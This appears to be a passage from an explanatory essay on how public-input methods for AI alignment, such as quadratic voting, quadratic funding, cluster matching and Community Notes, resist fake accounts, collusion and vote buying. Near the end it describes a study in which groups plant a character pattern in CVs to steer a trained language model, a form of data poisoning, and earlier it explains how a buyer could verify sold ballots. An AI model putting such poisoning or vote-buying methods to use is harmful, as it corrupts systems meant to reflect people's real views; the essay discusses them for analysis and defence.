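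Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, examined data from nine real panel selections. In four of them, the quotas alone guaranteed somebody a seat. Leximin, a common selection algorithm, can make matters worse because it raises the lowest chance of selection as far as it can without limiting the highest. If a rare combination of attributes helps it satisfy the quotas while keeping everyone else's chances fair, it may pick a person with that combination every time, and a volunteer who guesses the combination can falsely claim it. A rule that keeps the highest chance as low as possible resists lying best, but it often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance of selection.

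Baharav and Flanigan's alternative, Goldilocks, minimises the sum of the highest chance of selection divided by the average and the average divided by the lowest. In seven of the nine datasets, it came within 10 per cent of the best possible result for both the highest and the lowest chance. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes choosing among permitted panels as randomly as possible, and proves that under certain assumptions this limits the gains from lying as well as any method can.

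These algorithms reduce how much a volunteer can gain by lying, but they do not detect lies. People who run assemblies told Baharav and Flanigan that some volunteers misreport, usually acting alone, and tend to claim marginalised identities that are hard to verify. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that false claims of group membership persist even when organisers choose whom to invite. Quotas are safest for attributes that the original list records, such as age and sex in a population register, because organisers can check each volunteer's answer against the record.

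## Quadratic voting with false accounts and colluding voters

If a project gives each participant one vote per question, a majority that cares little can outvote a minority that cares a great deal. Suppose 60 people would each pay $1 to have chatbots follow a principle, and 40 would each pay $3 to prevent it. The principle wins 60 to 40, although it is worth $60 in total to its supporters and stopping it is worth $120 in total to its opponents.

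Rating scales, such as the −10 to +10 scale in OpenAI's study, let people show how strongly they feel, but people can exaggerate without giving anything up. Under quadratic voting, casting v votes on an issue costs v squared credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Someone with 100 credits can cast one vote on each of 100 issues, five on each of four, or ten on a single one.

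Quadratic voting lets minorities use their credits on the issues where they have most at stake. Matt Prewitt, president of the RadicalxChange Foundation, which promotes the method, told The Colorado Sun (2019) that this is quite appropriate when a majority is oppressing them. The method also suits pluralistic alignment because it can give weight to a religious minority's strong views without recording anyone's religion. Voters then gain nothing by falsely claiming to belong to a group, but they still gain influence from extra accounts and secret agreements.

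### Why the price is the square

In the original proposal, voters buy votes with money, and each voter's payment is split equally among the other voters. Suppose a voter believes that each extra vote raises their side's chance of winning by one in 1,000, and that winning is worth $10,000 to them. Each vote is then worth $10. The fifth vote costs $9, raising the total from $16 to $25, and the sixth would cost $11, so the voter stops at five. Someone to whom winning is worth $20,000 values each vote at $20. Their tenth vote costs $19 and the eleventh would cost $21, so they buy ten votes, twice as many as the first voter, because winning is worth twice as much to them.

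In general, let u be the value of winning and p the amount each vote raises the chance of winning. A voter who buys v votes expects to gain puv − v². This is greatest when the value of one more vote, pu, equals its cost, 2v, which gives v = pu/2. If p is the same for everyone, each side's total votes are proportional to its members' combined stakes. In the example with 60 supporters and 40 opponents, the opponents would cast twice as many votes as the supporters and win.

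Other pricing rules don't make votes proportional to a voter's stake. At a flat price per vote, anyone who values a vote at more than the price buys as many as they can afford. If v votes cost v cubed, votes rise only with the square root of the stake, so strong feelings count for too little. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) state that only a quadratic cost makes votes proportional to stake, and they show that the method approaches the best total outcome as the number of voters grows.

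The simple derivation assumes that all voters agree on p. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes that the proof that quadratic pricing is optimal rests on the same assumption. Lalley and Weyl found that p differs between voters once they respond to one another. In a lopsided contest, there is a tiny chance that one person with an extreme stake will buy about as many votes as everyone else combined. Such people become so rare in large populations that the efficiency result still holds.

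The theory also assumes that people act alone and vote to change the outcome, and it measures their stakes by what they would pay. Posner and Weyl's *Quadratic voting and the public good* discusses the objection that richer people can pay more for the same benefit. A developer can avoid this by giving every participant the same number of free credits, but then the efficiency result no longer follows. With a fixed budget, a self-interested voter spends every credit and divides the votes between issues in proportion to pu. Someone who cares intensely about two issues and someone who cares slightly about both will therefore cast the same number of votes, about 7.1 on each issue. Their credits show which issues matter most to each person, but not which person cares more.

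### Several accounts for one person

A person who spends 100 credits from one account gets 10 votes. If they divide those credits equally among four accounts, each account casts 5 votes with its 25 credits, for a total of 20. Dividing a fixed number of credits equally among k accounts multiplies the votes by √k, because each additional vote from the same account takes more credits than the last.

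Surveys would normally give every account its own credits, which makes the problem worse. Four accounts with 100 credits each cast 40 votes.

| Accounts | Votes if they share 100 credits | Votes if each gets 100 credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 13 | 36 | 130 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

Ordinary voting has the same weakness, since four accounts also give a person four times the votes. But quadratic voting also lets an attacker concentrate credits on one issue while honest people spread theirs. Take the earlier group of 20 members, 16 of whom support a principle. Suppose each member divides 100 credits equally among ten principles, which buys about 3.2 votes on each. The principle then leads by about 38 votes. Four false accounts that spend all their credits against it cast 40 votes and reverse the result. With one vote per account, reversing it took 13 false accounts.

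If all 20 members instead spent all their credits on that principle, the majority would be 120 votes and the attacker would again need 13 accounts. Quadratic voting therefore best protects a minority on issues its members already consider threatened, so an attacker can look for an issue they have neglected.

### Two people who trade votes

Real people with one account each can gain in a similar way by colluding. Suppose a teacher cares only about how chatbots treat children, and a nurse cares only about medical advice. Acting alone, each spends 100 credits on their own issue and casts 10 votes. If they agree to spend 50 credits each on both issues, each person casts √50, or about 7.1, votes per issue. Each issue then gets about 14.1 votes instead of 10, although their credits and preferences haven't changed.

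Suppose n colluders each have 100 credits and a different favourite issue. If each person spends 100/n credits on every one of the n issues, each issue gets n × √(100/n) = 10√n votes, which is √n times the 10 votes its supporter could cast alone. For example, a hundred colluders could each cast one vote on each of a hundred issues, giving every issue 100 votes.

The weak point of the deal is trust, as the table shows for the teacher and the nurse.

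| What they do | Votes for the teacher's issue | Votes for the nurse's issue |
|---|---|---|
| Each votes alone | 10 | 10 |
| Both keep the deal | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Only the nurse keeps it | 17.1 | 7.1 |

The teacher's issue gets more votes if the teacher breaks the deal, whatever the nurse does, and the same is true for the nurse. If neither can check how the other voted, two purely self-interested people would both cheat and end up with 10 votes each. Friends, colleagues and members of a campaign may trust one another enough to keep the deal and get more votes.

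An outside buyer can also exploit the fact that a participant's first vote on an issue takes only one credit. A participant who sells one of 100 credits can still cast 9.95 votes on their favourite issue instead of 10, while the buyer gets a full vote on an issue the seller does not care about. A company that bought one credit from each of 100 participants would have 100 votes, as many as ten people could cast by spending all their credits on one issue. Under ordinary voting, people who sell their vote on a question give up all their influence on it, though they may not mind if they have no opinion. Quadratic voting also lets buyers collect small amounts of influence from people who would never sell all their credits.

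People who merely agree do not get this advantage. If two teachers both care only about how chatbots treat children, each spends 100 credits on that issue and together they cast 20 votes. They could not do better by coordinating, and the total correctly reflects two people with the same priority. The teacher and the nurse each appear from their votes to be moderately concerned about both issues. Two honest people who cared equally about both would submit identical ballots, so a developer could not tell the pairs apart from these votes alone. Some proposed rules discount correlated votes, but the same ambiguity applies to them.

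When voters pay with money, even people who agree can gain by coordinating. Each normally ignores how their votes benefit the others, and so buys fewer than would be best for the group. A group of 100 that acted as one would buy 100 times as many votes with the same total stake in the outcome.

A LessWrong discussion, *quadratic voting and collusion*, includes the argument that an open coalition, such as the one between the Teamsters union and the civil rights movement, is not collusion because it deceives nobody. Openness makes a coalition easier to defend, but participants who did not join lose just as much influence as they would if it were secret.

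### How many colluders it takes

Weyl, one of the inventors of quadratic voting, gives its most detailed defence in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (2015). He estimates how large a conspiracy would have to be to do serious damage in a vote the size of California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage. He assumes that the conspirators are the people with the most extreme stakes, or that one such person controls all the fake accounts.

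| Threat | Approximate number needed |
|---|---|
| Colluders whom nobody expects | 3 to 7 |
| Colluders in a lopsided vote, if each must also gain by keeping the deal | nearly 100 |
| Colluders in a lopsided vote whom other voters expect | 1,000 |
| Fake accounts that nobody expects | 12 to 24 |
| Fake accounts that other voters expect | hundreds of thousands |

Weyl considers a severe threat unlikely in large populations, mainly because members of a conspiracy are tempted to leave the paying to others, and voters who suspect a conspiracy buy more votes to counter it. A group large enough to overcome both would probably attract the authorities' attention. However, the first row shows that a handful of people could succeed if they trusted one another and nobody suspected them.

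The analysis is also less certain than it may appear from the table. Weyl used approximations instead of full proofs and reported about 90 per cent confidence in some results and 75 per cent in others. The later published version of *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* still depends, according to its abstract, on conjectures that researchers have proved only in similar settings.

This reassurance is much weaker when a developer gives free credits to a small sample. In Weyl's model, the number of unexpected fake accounts needed grows roughly with the sixth root of the number of voters, which is about 3 for 1,000 participants. The figure would depend on the participants' stakes, but it would be far below California's. The model also assumes that attackers pay for the votes their fake accounts cast, whereas a survey gives each account credits and often a fee. Honest participants who suspected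 an attack could add votes only by taking credits away from other issues.

Critics have focused on organised groups. *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, considers the version in which everyone gets the same number of points to spend across many elections, and identifies collusion as the greatest concern. Posner and Weyl discuss a paper by Louis Kaplow and Scott Duke Kominers, who argue that social movements could influence how many votes their members buy. Under ordinary voting, a movement can persuade people or get them to vote, but it cannot raise the number of votes each supporter casts.

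Posner and Weyl reply that collusion may be little worse than vote buying already is. In their example, a person who could buy 10 votes for $100 instead recruits 99 friends, and all 100 people buy one vote for $1 each. The scheme gains 90 votes with 99 recruits, while buying the votes of 99 people in an ordinary election would gain 99. The comparison is fair as a count of people, but it understates the danger when credits are free, because each recruit gives up only one credit in 100 and so has little reason to refuse.

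Laboratory evidence on collusion comes mostly from an older method, VCG, in which people state what an outcome is worth to them and pay only if their own statement changes the result. Two people who both state $1 billion can get any outcome for free, because neither changes the result alone. Posner and Weyl report that such schemes were common in experiments. Quadratic voting charges for every vote, so colluders cannot win for free, but the experiments suggest that people find and use such loopholes.

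### Secret ballots in Colorado

Democrats in Colorado's legislature ran an early political test of quadratic voting in 2019, when more than 100 bills costing over $120 million in total were competing for $40 million, according to The Colorado Sun. The year before, House Democrats had each given one vote apiece to 15 bills, and many bills had ended up almost tied. Chris Hansen, the representative who introduced quadratic voting, said it ranked the bills more clearly, with a bill on equal pay for women in first place. Members gave their own bills some extra votes but did not use all their votes on them.

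Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, and their budget chair thought this simpler method produced a similar outcome. Nobody can say how much the voting method mattered, partly because party leaders still shaped the final list and funded some bills that had ranked low.

Two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and tax refunds, received few votes. Hansen believed that members did not want to waste credits on bills that were certain to go ahead. This fits the theory, in which people spend according to how much they care and how likely their votes are to matter. A developer could misread such a result as a sign that people don't care. For example, a principle against helping with a murder might receive hardly any votes if everyone assumes that a chatbot will refuse anyway.

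The legislature had no problem with fake accounts because it knew who its members were. Denver District Court's *Order re* (2024) describes how RadicalxChange emailed each legislator unique voting links, added up the votes and destroyed the individual ballots. That secrecy made deals hard to enforce, but it also prevents anyone from looking for signs of them now.

The court ruled in January 2024 that quadratic voting was lawful but that the secret ballots broke Colorado's open meetings law. In April, the Democrats announced a survey that would publish each lawmaker's choices, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats are eliminating secrecy from a survey* (2024). *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*, by Goodland, reports that the new process replaced the quadratic system. Publishing the choices helps the public hold lawmakers to account and lets lawmakers check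 whether colleagues kept their promises.

The case for secrecy is stronger in a survey of values, because ordinary participants are not accountable to voters. The LessWrong discussion quotes Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, arguing that people should be unable to prove how they voted even if they want to. Posner and Weyl describe security designs by Sunoo Park and Ron Rivest that are meant to keep quadratic votes secret, but say that researchers still need to adapt them to versions of quadratic voting that use credits.

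Publishing individual answers under pseudonyms, as several AI projects do, would fall short of this standard. A buyer could tell each seller to mark their ballot with a different pattern of votes on minor issues. If sellers can cast one vote for, one vote against or no vote on each of six such issues, there are 3⁶, or 729, possible patterns. Each pattern uses at most 6 credits, which leaves the seller at least 94 of their 100 credits for the issue the buyer cares about. Before paying, the buyer could find each seller's pattern in the published data and check how they voted on that issue. Releasing only the totals would prevent this, but would also stop other researchers from studying how people's answers relate to one another.

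### Quadratic funding and its matching pool

Much of the field evidence on fake accounts comes from a related method for distributing money. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that if donors give a project amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project should receive:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A project receives $100 if one donor gives $100, but $10,000 (100²) if a hundred donors each give $1. A matching pool from a government or philanthropist supplies the other $9,900.

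People give too little to things that benefit everyone because they count only their own benefit, and the formula corrects this. Let S be the sum of the square roots of the donations cᵢ. One more dollar from donor i raises the project's funding by S/√cᵢ dollars. The donor keeps giving until that extra funding is worth $1 to them, at which point each extra dollar of funding is worth √cᵢ/S dollars to them. These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so the last dollar of funding is worth exactly one dollar to the donors as a whole, which is the best level of funding under the paper's assumptions.

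Because funding pools are limited, Buterin and colleagues also give a version that pays a fraction α of the full formula plus 1 − α of the plain sum of donations. In their fraud example, α is 0.1 and one person poses as 20 donors who each give x dollars to that person's own project. The fraudster pays 20x and receives 0.1 × (20√x)², or 40x, doubling the money.

The true profit would be higher, because the example leaves out the second part of the formula, which returns another 0.9 × 20x, or 18x, and brings the fraudster's total receipts to 58x. In general, k accounts make a profit of αk(k − 1)x. The paper puts the smallest profitable fraud at 1/α accounts, or 10 in this case, but under the full formula even two accounts make a small profit. Going from 20 accounts to 40 raises the profit from 38x to 156x, as long as the pool has enough money to pay it.

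Fake accounts therefore gain an attacker more from a matching pool than from quadratic voting. Doubling the number of accounts brings in about four times the cash profit from the pool, money that honest projects would otherwise have received. In quadratic voting, it only doubles the attacker's votes, and the attacker still has to win.

Real donors can collude too, but they may cheat one another. In another of the paper's examples, 100 people each give $1,000 to a project, which receives $1 million from the first part of the formula. They split the money equally, and each makes a profit of $9,000. A member who secretly gives nothing makes $801 more, so the collusion may fail. One person with 100 accounts has no partners who could cheat. Buterin and colleagues therefore treat identity verification as essential, and they also recommend audits of small, highly funded groups and heavy fines for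 fraud.

### Fake donors on Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has used this method in regular donation rounds and has published figures on suspected fake accounts. Bernardineli (2021), in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12*, reports that human reviewers, fixed rules and a machine-learning model together flagged 8,100 of 28,987 users, or 27.9 per cent. Flagged users made 21.7 per cent of the donations but gave only about 12 per cent of the money. This pattern is consistent with manipulation, because the formula rewards small gifts from many accounts, but some honest donors also give small amounts.

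The true number of fakes is much less certain. Bernardineli estimates that 26.3 per cent of users were sybils if the count includes manual flags called squelches, and 16.4 per cent if it does not. The second estimate implies about 4,750 fake accounts. There were at most 850 squelches, so at least 7,250 other flags remain, and about a third or more of those would be wrong if the second estimate is correct. In round 14, Gitcoin flagged 36 per cent of users, about 1.6 times as many as it estimated human reviewers would have flagged.

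Many of the fake accounts may not have been trying to get money from the matching pool. Gitcoin's *Sybil Analysis* describes donors who "spray" small gifts across many projects, perhaps because they hope for a future giveaway of digital tokens or want an automated account to look human. They resemble the bogus respondents in paid surveys. Others were plainly targeting the pool, such as the people Gitcoin found in round 9 who had created several identities to donate or several copies of the same project. Gitcoin deactivated the accounts and rejected the projects.

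Gitcoin also tried to make extra accounts less valuable. According to Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, a donor's influence on matching started at 50 per cent and rose to as much as 150 per cent for those who linked verified accounts, from Google logins to proofs of personhood. This kept the rounds open to people who could not or would not verify themselves. But an unverified account still had a third of the influence of a fully verified one, and it took much less effort to create.

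Gitcoin's rates do not apply directly to value surveys, because its donors used digital wallets, which anyone can create in large numbers, while survey companies usually check identity more closely. But the rounds show that people will create thousands of fake accounts when each one might bring in a little money, and paid surveys offer money for every account.

### Quadratic voting in an AI project

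None of the large value-gathering projects in the first section used quadratic voting, but at least one smaller study did. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) recruited 114 US residents through CloudResearch and paid them $30 each. The participants looked at a language model's account of a video from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and with one another, and voted on four options for improving such accounts.

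The researchers compared quadratic voting, which 59 people used, with weighted voting, in which votes are proportional to the tokens spent. In half of the groups everyone had the same number of tokens, and in the other half a fifth of the participants held 80 per cent of them. All four groups ranked the options in the same order, measured by the average share of tokens that participants gave each one. "Provide more specific facts" always came first, with 33 to 43 per cent.

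The voting method had a clearer effect on what participants thought of the process. Those who used quadratic voting with equal tokens were especially likely to trust it. Sharma and colleagues also conclude that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants significantly more influence than one vote each would have. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because none of the groups used one vote each.

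The experiment compared voting rules and did not test defences against fake accounts. Each participant received a digital wallet at sign-up, and the system identified voters by wallet address instead of real-world identity. Recruitment through a survey company would have made it harder to join many times, but the researchers also propose adding the system to products such as ChatGPT, where people can easily open a second account.

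The paper presents quadratic voting as a way to stop a few people with many tokens from dominating. In the unequal groups, each participant in the richest fifth had 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. Weighted voting gave the richer participant 16 times as many votes on an issue, while quadratic voting reduced this to √16, or 4, times as many. If tokens could move between accounts, the richer participant could divide them equally among 16 accounts and regain the 16-fold advantage.

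## Telling coordination from genuine agreement

Suppose ten people from one village believe that chatbots should never advise a family to sell its ancestral land, and each spends 100 credits on that principle in a quadratic vote. One person with ten accounts could cast the same ten ballots, and no calculation that uses only the ballots can distinguish the two cases.

A personhood check would expose the ten accounts, but it would not detect all coordination. Gitcoin's *WTF is Cluster Matching QF* gives the example of four donors who work for the same company, which told them to support a project that benefits it. Each is a real person with one account, but they did not decide independently. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, argue that "good" natural coordination and "bad" planned coordination are mathematically the same. Instead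 of trying to identify cheats, they therefore give less weight to agreement between people who are already connected, whatever their reason for agreeing.

### Discounting pairs who agree

Buterin proposed an early version of this idea for quadratic funding in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*. Under the ordinary formula, every pair of donors who give amounts cᵢ and cⱼ to the same project brings it 2√(cᵢcⱼ) in matching money. Buterin multiplies each pair's amount by

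k = M / (M + T)

where T is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects that both donors support, and M is a number the organiser chooses. The more two donors' gifts overlap, the closer k gets to zero.

The table shows what ten donors to one project would bring it if M were $10.

| Gift from each donor | Matching money, ordinary formula | Matching money, with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $900 | $450 |
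| $100 | $9,000 | $818 |
| $1,000 | $90,000 | $891 |

No pair can bring in more than 2M, or $20, so ten donors, who form 45 pairs, can get at most $900. The limit grows with the number of pairs, so 20 accounts, which form 190 pairs, could get up to $3,800. The discount stops a few accounts from draining the pool with huge gifts, but the organiser still needs another way to limit the number of accounts. Buterin suggests a lower M for accounts that have passed weaker identity checks.

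The figures are the same whether the ten donors are villagers or one person's accounts. In the discussion under the proposal, a reader objected that unconnected people who all care about climate change would lose influence because they support the same projects. Buterin accepted that the formula discriminates against genuinely strong preferences, but considered this partly an advantage, because close-knit groups can already organise through social pressure or local taxes and so need less help from the matching pool.

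That argument is reasonable for money, because a village can raise funds for its own well, but it is weaker for values. The villagers can't make a chatbot respect their view of land by raising a local tax, and the vote may be their only influence over the chatbot.

The discount may make little difference to most projects. A later comment on *Pairwise coordination subsidies* compares the two formulas using data from Gitcoin's seventh round. More projects lost money than gained it, but each loss was about $100 or less.

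### Pooling votes by group

Connection-oriented cluster matching, which Miller, Weyl and Erichsen developed, discounts whole groups instead of pairs. Lexicon's *Plural Voting Model* explains how a voting tool uses it. If everyone belongs to exactly one group, the formula reduces to a simple rule. The organiser adds up the credits V that each group spends on an option, takes the square root, and adds the results:

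score = √V₁ + √V₂ + …

In Lexicon's example, three colleagues each spend 4 credits on option 1 and 1 credit on option 2. Two other people, who know neither each other nor the colleagues, each spend 2 credits on option 2.

| Rule | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting | √4 + √4 + √4 = 6 | 1 + 1 + 1 + √2 + √2 = 5.83 |
| Cluster matching | √12 = 3.46 | √3 + √2 + √2 = 4.56 |

Option 1 wins under quadratic voting, but option 2 wins under cluster matching because its support comes from three groups. Cluster matching further discounts the votes of people who belong to several groups. Three unconnected people who spend 4 credits each produce a score of 6. If two of them share a group, the score falls to 4.83, and if one of those two also shares a group with the third person, it falls to 4.24.

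Under this rule, the ten villagers' 1,000 credits give them √1,000, or about 31.6, votes instead of 100, the same number one person with 1,000 credits would get. The villagers lose more than two-thirds of their influence because they live in the same place and agree.

The rule also gives people a reason to lie if the groups are self-declared. An eleventh supporter who names the same village adds 1.5 votes, while one who claims a group that nobody else has named adds 10. If the person with ten accounts claims a different village on each, those accounts keep all 100 votes, three times as many as the real village. Unlike rules that weight every group equally, cluster matching rewards people for claiming a group of any size, as long as the option's other supporters don't belong to it. It also gives the honest villagers a reason not to mention their village.

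In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) leave open how to encourage truthful answers when people choose their own groups. They suggest using existing records where possible, such as a company's departments or a city's neighbourhoods. Gitcoin had no such records for its donors. It looked instead at public digital records of event attendance and membership, but only about 20 per cent of donors had any. It then tried grouping donors only if they had supported exactly the same set of projects, but dropped this because colluders could easily appear unconnected by varying their smaller donations.

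Gitcoin eventually treated each project's donors as a group. For every pair of groups, the revised formula uses only the donors who belong to one group but not the other, and it adds matching money only if both sides supported the project. Since late 2023, organisers have used this formula, alone or blended with the ordinary one, in 32 of 38 funding rounds, and those rounds distributed about $4 million.

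All eight volunteer organisers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed thought the new formula distributed money better. But one described a case of the villagers' problem, in which the formula reduced the influence of several donors who had followed the same projects for years and independently reached the same conclusion about them. The interviews show that organisers liked the results but can't show how much collusion the formula prevented. The formula also did well in simulations where the groups were a poor guide to who cared about whom, but nobody in those simulations lied about their group to gain influence.

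*A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) suggests that the same approach could inform decisions about AI alignment. A developer who adopted it would need to know which groups participants belong to, and for religion or ethnicity that usually means asking them.

### Support from people who usually disagree

Bridging methods avoid this question by inferring people's viewpoints from their votes, as Polis does. They favour statements that win support from people who usually disagree. The best-studied example is Community Notes on the social network X (formerly Twitter), where volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) described the method and reported tests in which people who saw the selected notes were significantly less likely to share the posts.

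The rating model predicts the rating that a person u gives a note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this person is compared with others. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the person and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to left and right in politics. The number iₙ is the note's helpfulness after the model has allowed for viewpoint. X normally shows a note only if iₙ is above 0.40.

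Software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on iₙ is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the model attributes support to shared viewpoint where possible. The table applies the published penalties to three simple cases. In each case, raters are at −0.5 or +0.5 on the scale, μ is 0.17 and all raters are equally generous.

| Who rated the note | Estimated helpfulness (iₙ) | Shown at a threshold of 0.40? |
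|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally, all "helpful" | 0.72 | yes |
| Only one side, all "helpful" | 0.35 | no |
| One side "helpful", the other "not helpful" | 0.29 | no |

In this simplified version, the second row would be the same for ten raters or ten thousand. Someone with many accounts therefore gains nothing if those accounts all appear to share a viewpoint, and the same is true of ten honest villagers who always vote alike. That may be acceptable for a rule meant to govern a chatbot's replies to everyone. But a developer who wants to adapt a model to a particular community should not use bridging to choose the principles, because outsiders are least likely to support the views that set that community apart.

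### Coordinated raters on Community Notes

A person's viewpoint score depends on their past ratings, so accounts can build rating histories that make them appear to disagree, then support the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk in simulations with X's public data. Of the notes with at least 10 ratings and below-median scores, up to 10.7 per cent could have passed the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. None of the notes that scored low enough for X to label them unhelpful could have done so. In rare cases, a "not helpful" rating raises a note's score.

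These figures apply only to the rating model. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and requires a minimum number of "helpful" ratings from each side. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at X's parent company, xAI, and the lead researcher was an intern there, so they had the chance to fix the problem as well as report it.

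Their main remedy resembles choosing participants by lot. X now calculates a separate score from ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds a note if this score differs too much from the overall one. An attacker can choose which notes to rate but not which notes X asks about. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts if X asked a random 1 per cent of contributors about each note.

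Raters can also manipulate Community Notes by blocking helpful notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published software on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. When about 20 per cent of raters deliberately rated helpful notes that leaned to one side as unhelpful, the system published only 1 per cent of that side's notes, down from around 20 per cent. The other side's notes were hardly affected. In a polarised population, as few as 5 per cent of raters could be enough.

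The data Truong and colleagues used included more than 1.1 million raters on X, so 5 to 20 per cent would be roughly 58,000 to 230,000 people. In a values project with 1,000 participants, the same share would be 50 to 200 people. The software is designed to remove people whose ratings often conflict with the final results, but a large enough group changes those results and so stops looking unusual. Even without manipulation, the system left at least 30 per cent of helpful notes unpublished. The exact thresholds depend on the researchers' assumptions about how honest people behave.

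Evidence from the real system shows how hard such a campaign is to identify. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed and found that 30.2 per cent later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. Once a note appeared, people with views similar to its author's tended to give it more support, and people with opposing views gave it more negative ratings. Notes on politics and health were especially likely to disappear.

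An organised group could produce this pattern, but so could thousands of people who each saw a note they disliked and rated it down. Chuai and colleagues can show that negative ratings contributed substantially to the notes' disappearance, but they can't tell from the ratings alone whether anyone planned them.

### Votes that nobody can prove

Secret ballots make deals hard to enforce, as in Colorado's legislature. But voters may still keep evidence of their vote, such as a digital receipt, and show it to a buyer. Receipt-free voting leaves them no proof of how they voted. RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting* lists MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure) among the tools that can reduce vote buying.

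Suppose a landowner offers each villager £5 to vote against the principle about ancestral land, and asks to see the vote. Under MACI, voters register a digital key, sign their votes with it and encrypt them so that only the operator can read them. A villager can secretly replace their key by sending an encrypted message, then use the old key to sign the vote the landowner wants and show it to the landowner. The operator will ignore that vote, but the landowner can't tell it from a valid one. The villager can then use the new key to vote as they wish.

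At the end, the operator publishes the totals with a zero-knowledge proof that it counted the valid votes correctly. It therefore cannot falsify the result undetected, but it can read every vote and could tell the landowner how each villager voted. A developer might ask an independent organisation to run the vote, or divide the operator's key among several organisations so that none can read the votes alone.

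MACI also fails if the landowner takes control of the villagers' keys when they register, or stays with them until voting closes. Published totals can reveal how people voted. If a project reports results by village and all ten villagers voted for the principle, the landowner knows nobody kept the deal.

Receipt-free voting mainly weakens agreements that depend on payment or threats, which are usually the ones a project has most reason to prevent. The teacher and the nurse in the earlier example could still trade votes if they trust each other, and the villagers would still vote the same way because they already want to. Receipt-free voting also doesn't stop one person from voting with ten accounts, since that person doesn't need proof from anyone else.

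Secrecy makes other checks harder. X publishes its ratings after 48 hours, which helps attackers study the system but also allowed Selvam and colleagues, Truong and colleagues, and Chuai and colleagues to find its weaknesses. Under MACI, the operator could in principle apply a bridging formula to the encrypted votes and prove that it had done so correctly, but outside researchers could not examine individual votes for problems that the formula missed.

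### When organising is legitimate

If the employees in Gitcoin's example had discussed the project over lunch and decided they liked it, they would have made the same donations as they did when the company instructed them. Gitcoin concludes that the line between harmful collusion and healthy cooperation is fuzzy and not worth drawing, because both have the same effect on the funding.

That may be true for a funding formula, but a survey of values is supposed to find out what people think. An employee who votes as instructed misreports their own opinion, unlike one who changed their mind over lunch. A useful test is whether people would still vote the same way if the organiser couldn't see their votes, reward them or punish them. The villagers would pass this test even if a local activist had persuaded them all at a public meeting, but the employees would fail it if they voted only to please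 their manager.

The test has limits, because the teacher and the nurse would keep their deal without any reward or threat from an organiser, even though each casts votes on an issue they don't care about. A project meant to measure priorities should count such a deal as a distortion, while one meant as a negotiation between groups could reasonably allow it. Participants can't know whether these deals are allowed unless the project tells them before they vote.

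Organisers can't apply this test with a formula, because it depends on what happened before the vote. They can ask participants whether anyone paid or instructed them, provide a confidential way to report pressure, and look into sudden bursts of registrations. They can also tell participants that they may campaign openly but may not pay for votes or use several accounts.

### Users who coordinate their data

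Some researchers study coordination as a way people might protect their own interests. In algorithmic collective action, people who supply data to a system agree to change that data together so that the system treats them or their cause differently. For example, delivery drivers have coordinated to raise their pay, and fans have coordinated to promote a musician.

*Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) tested how members' mistakes affect a group's coordinated attempt to influence a model. The researchers trained a language model to predict suitable careers from CVs. Group members inserted a particular character into their CVs after every 20 words, so that the model would learn to link this pattern to a career the group had chosen. The researchers had some members use the wrong character or put it in the wrong places. In certain conditions, these mistakes cut the group's success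 rate from almost 100 per cent to under 60 per cent.

A larger group did not always do better. A group that supplied 0.25 per cent of the data, with 10 per cent of its members making mistakes, outperformed one that supplied 0.5 per cent, with 40 per cent making mistakes. The larger group still supplied more correct contributions, at 0.3 per cent of the data compared with 0.225 per cent, so its faulty contributions must have weakened the effect of the correct ones. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests that a faulty contribution does the most harm when it resembles the intended signal but points the model towards a different answer.

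Groups can also obstruct each other without meaning to. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups that planted different signals in the same set of CVs. Each could succeed nearly 100 per cent of the time alone, but the rate could fall to nearly 25 per cent when both acted at once.

These percentages don't carry over to preference data, because the groups planted artificial patterns in a CV classifier instead of voting on how a chatbot should behave. But the finding about mistakes suggests that ten villagers who agree to campaign together will coordinate less reliably than one person with ten accounts, because villagers will misunderstand instructions, forget to vote or change their minds. A project that relies on coordination being difficult to protect it from manipulation would therefore hinder real movements more than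 fake ones.

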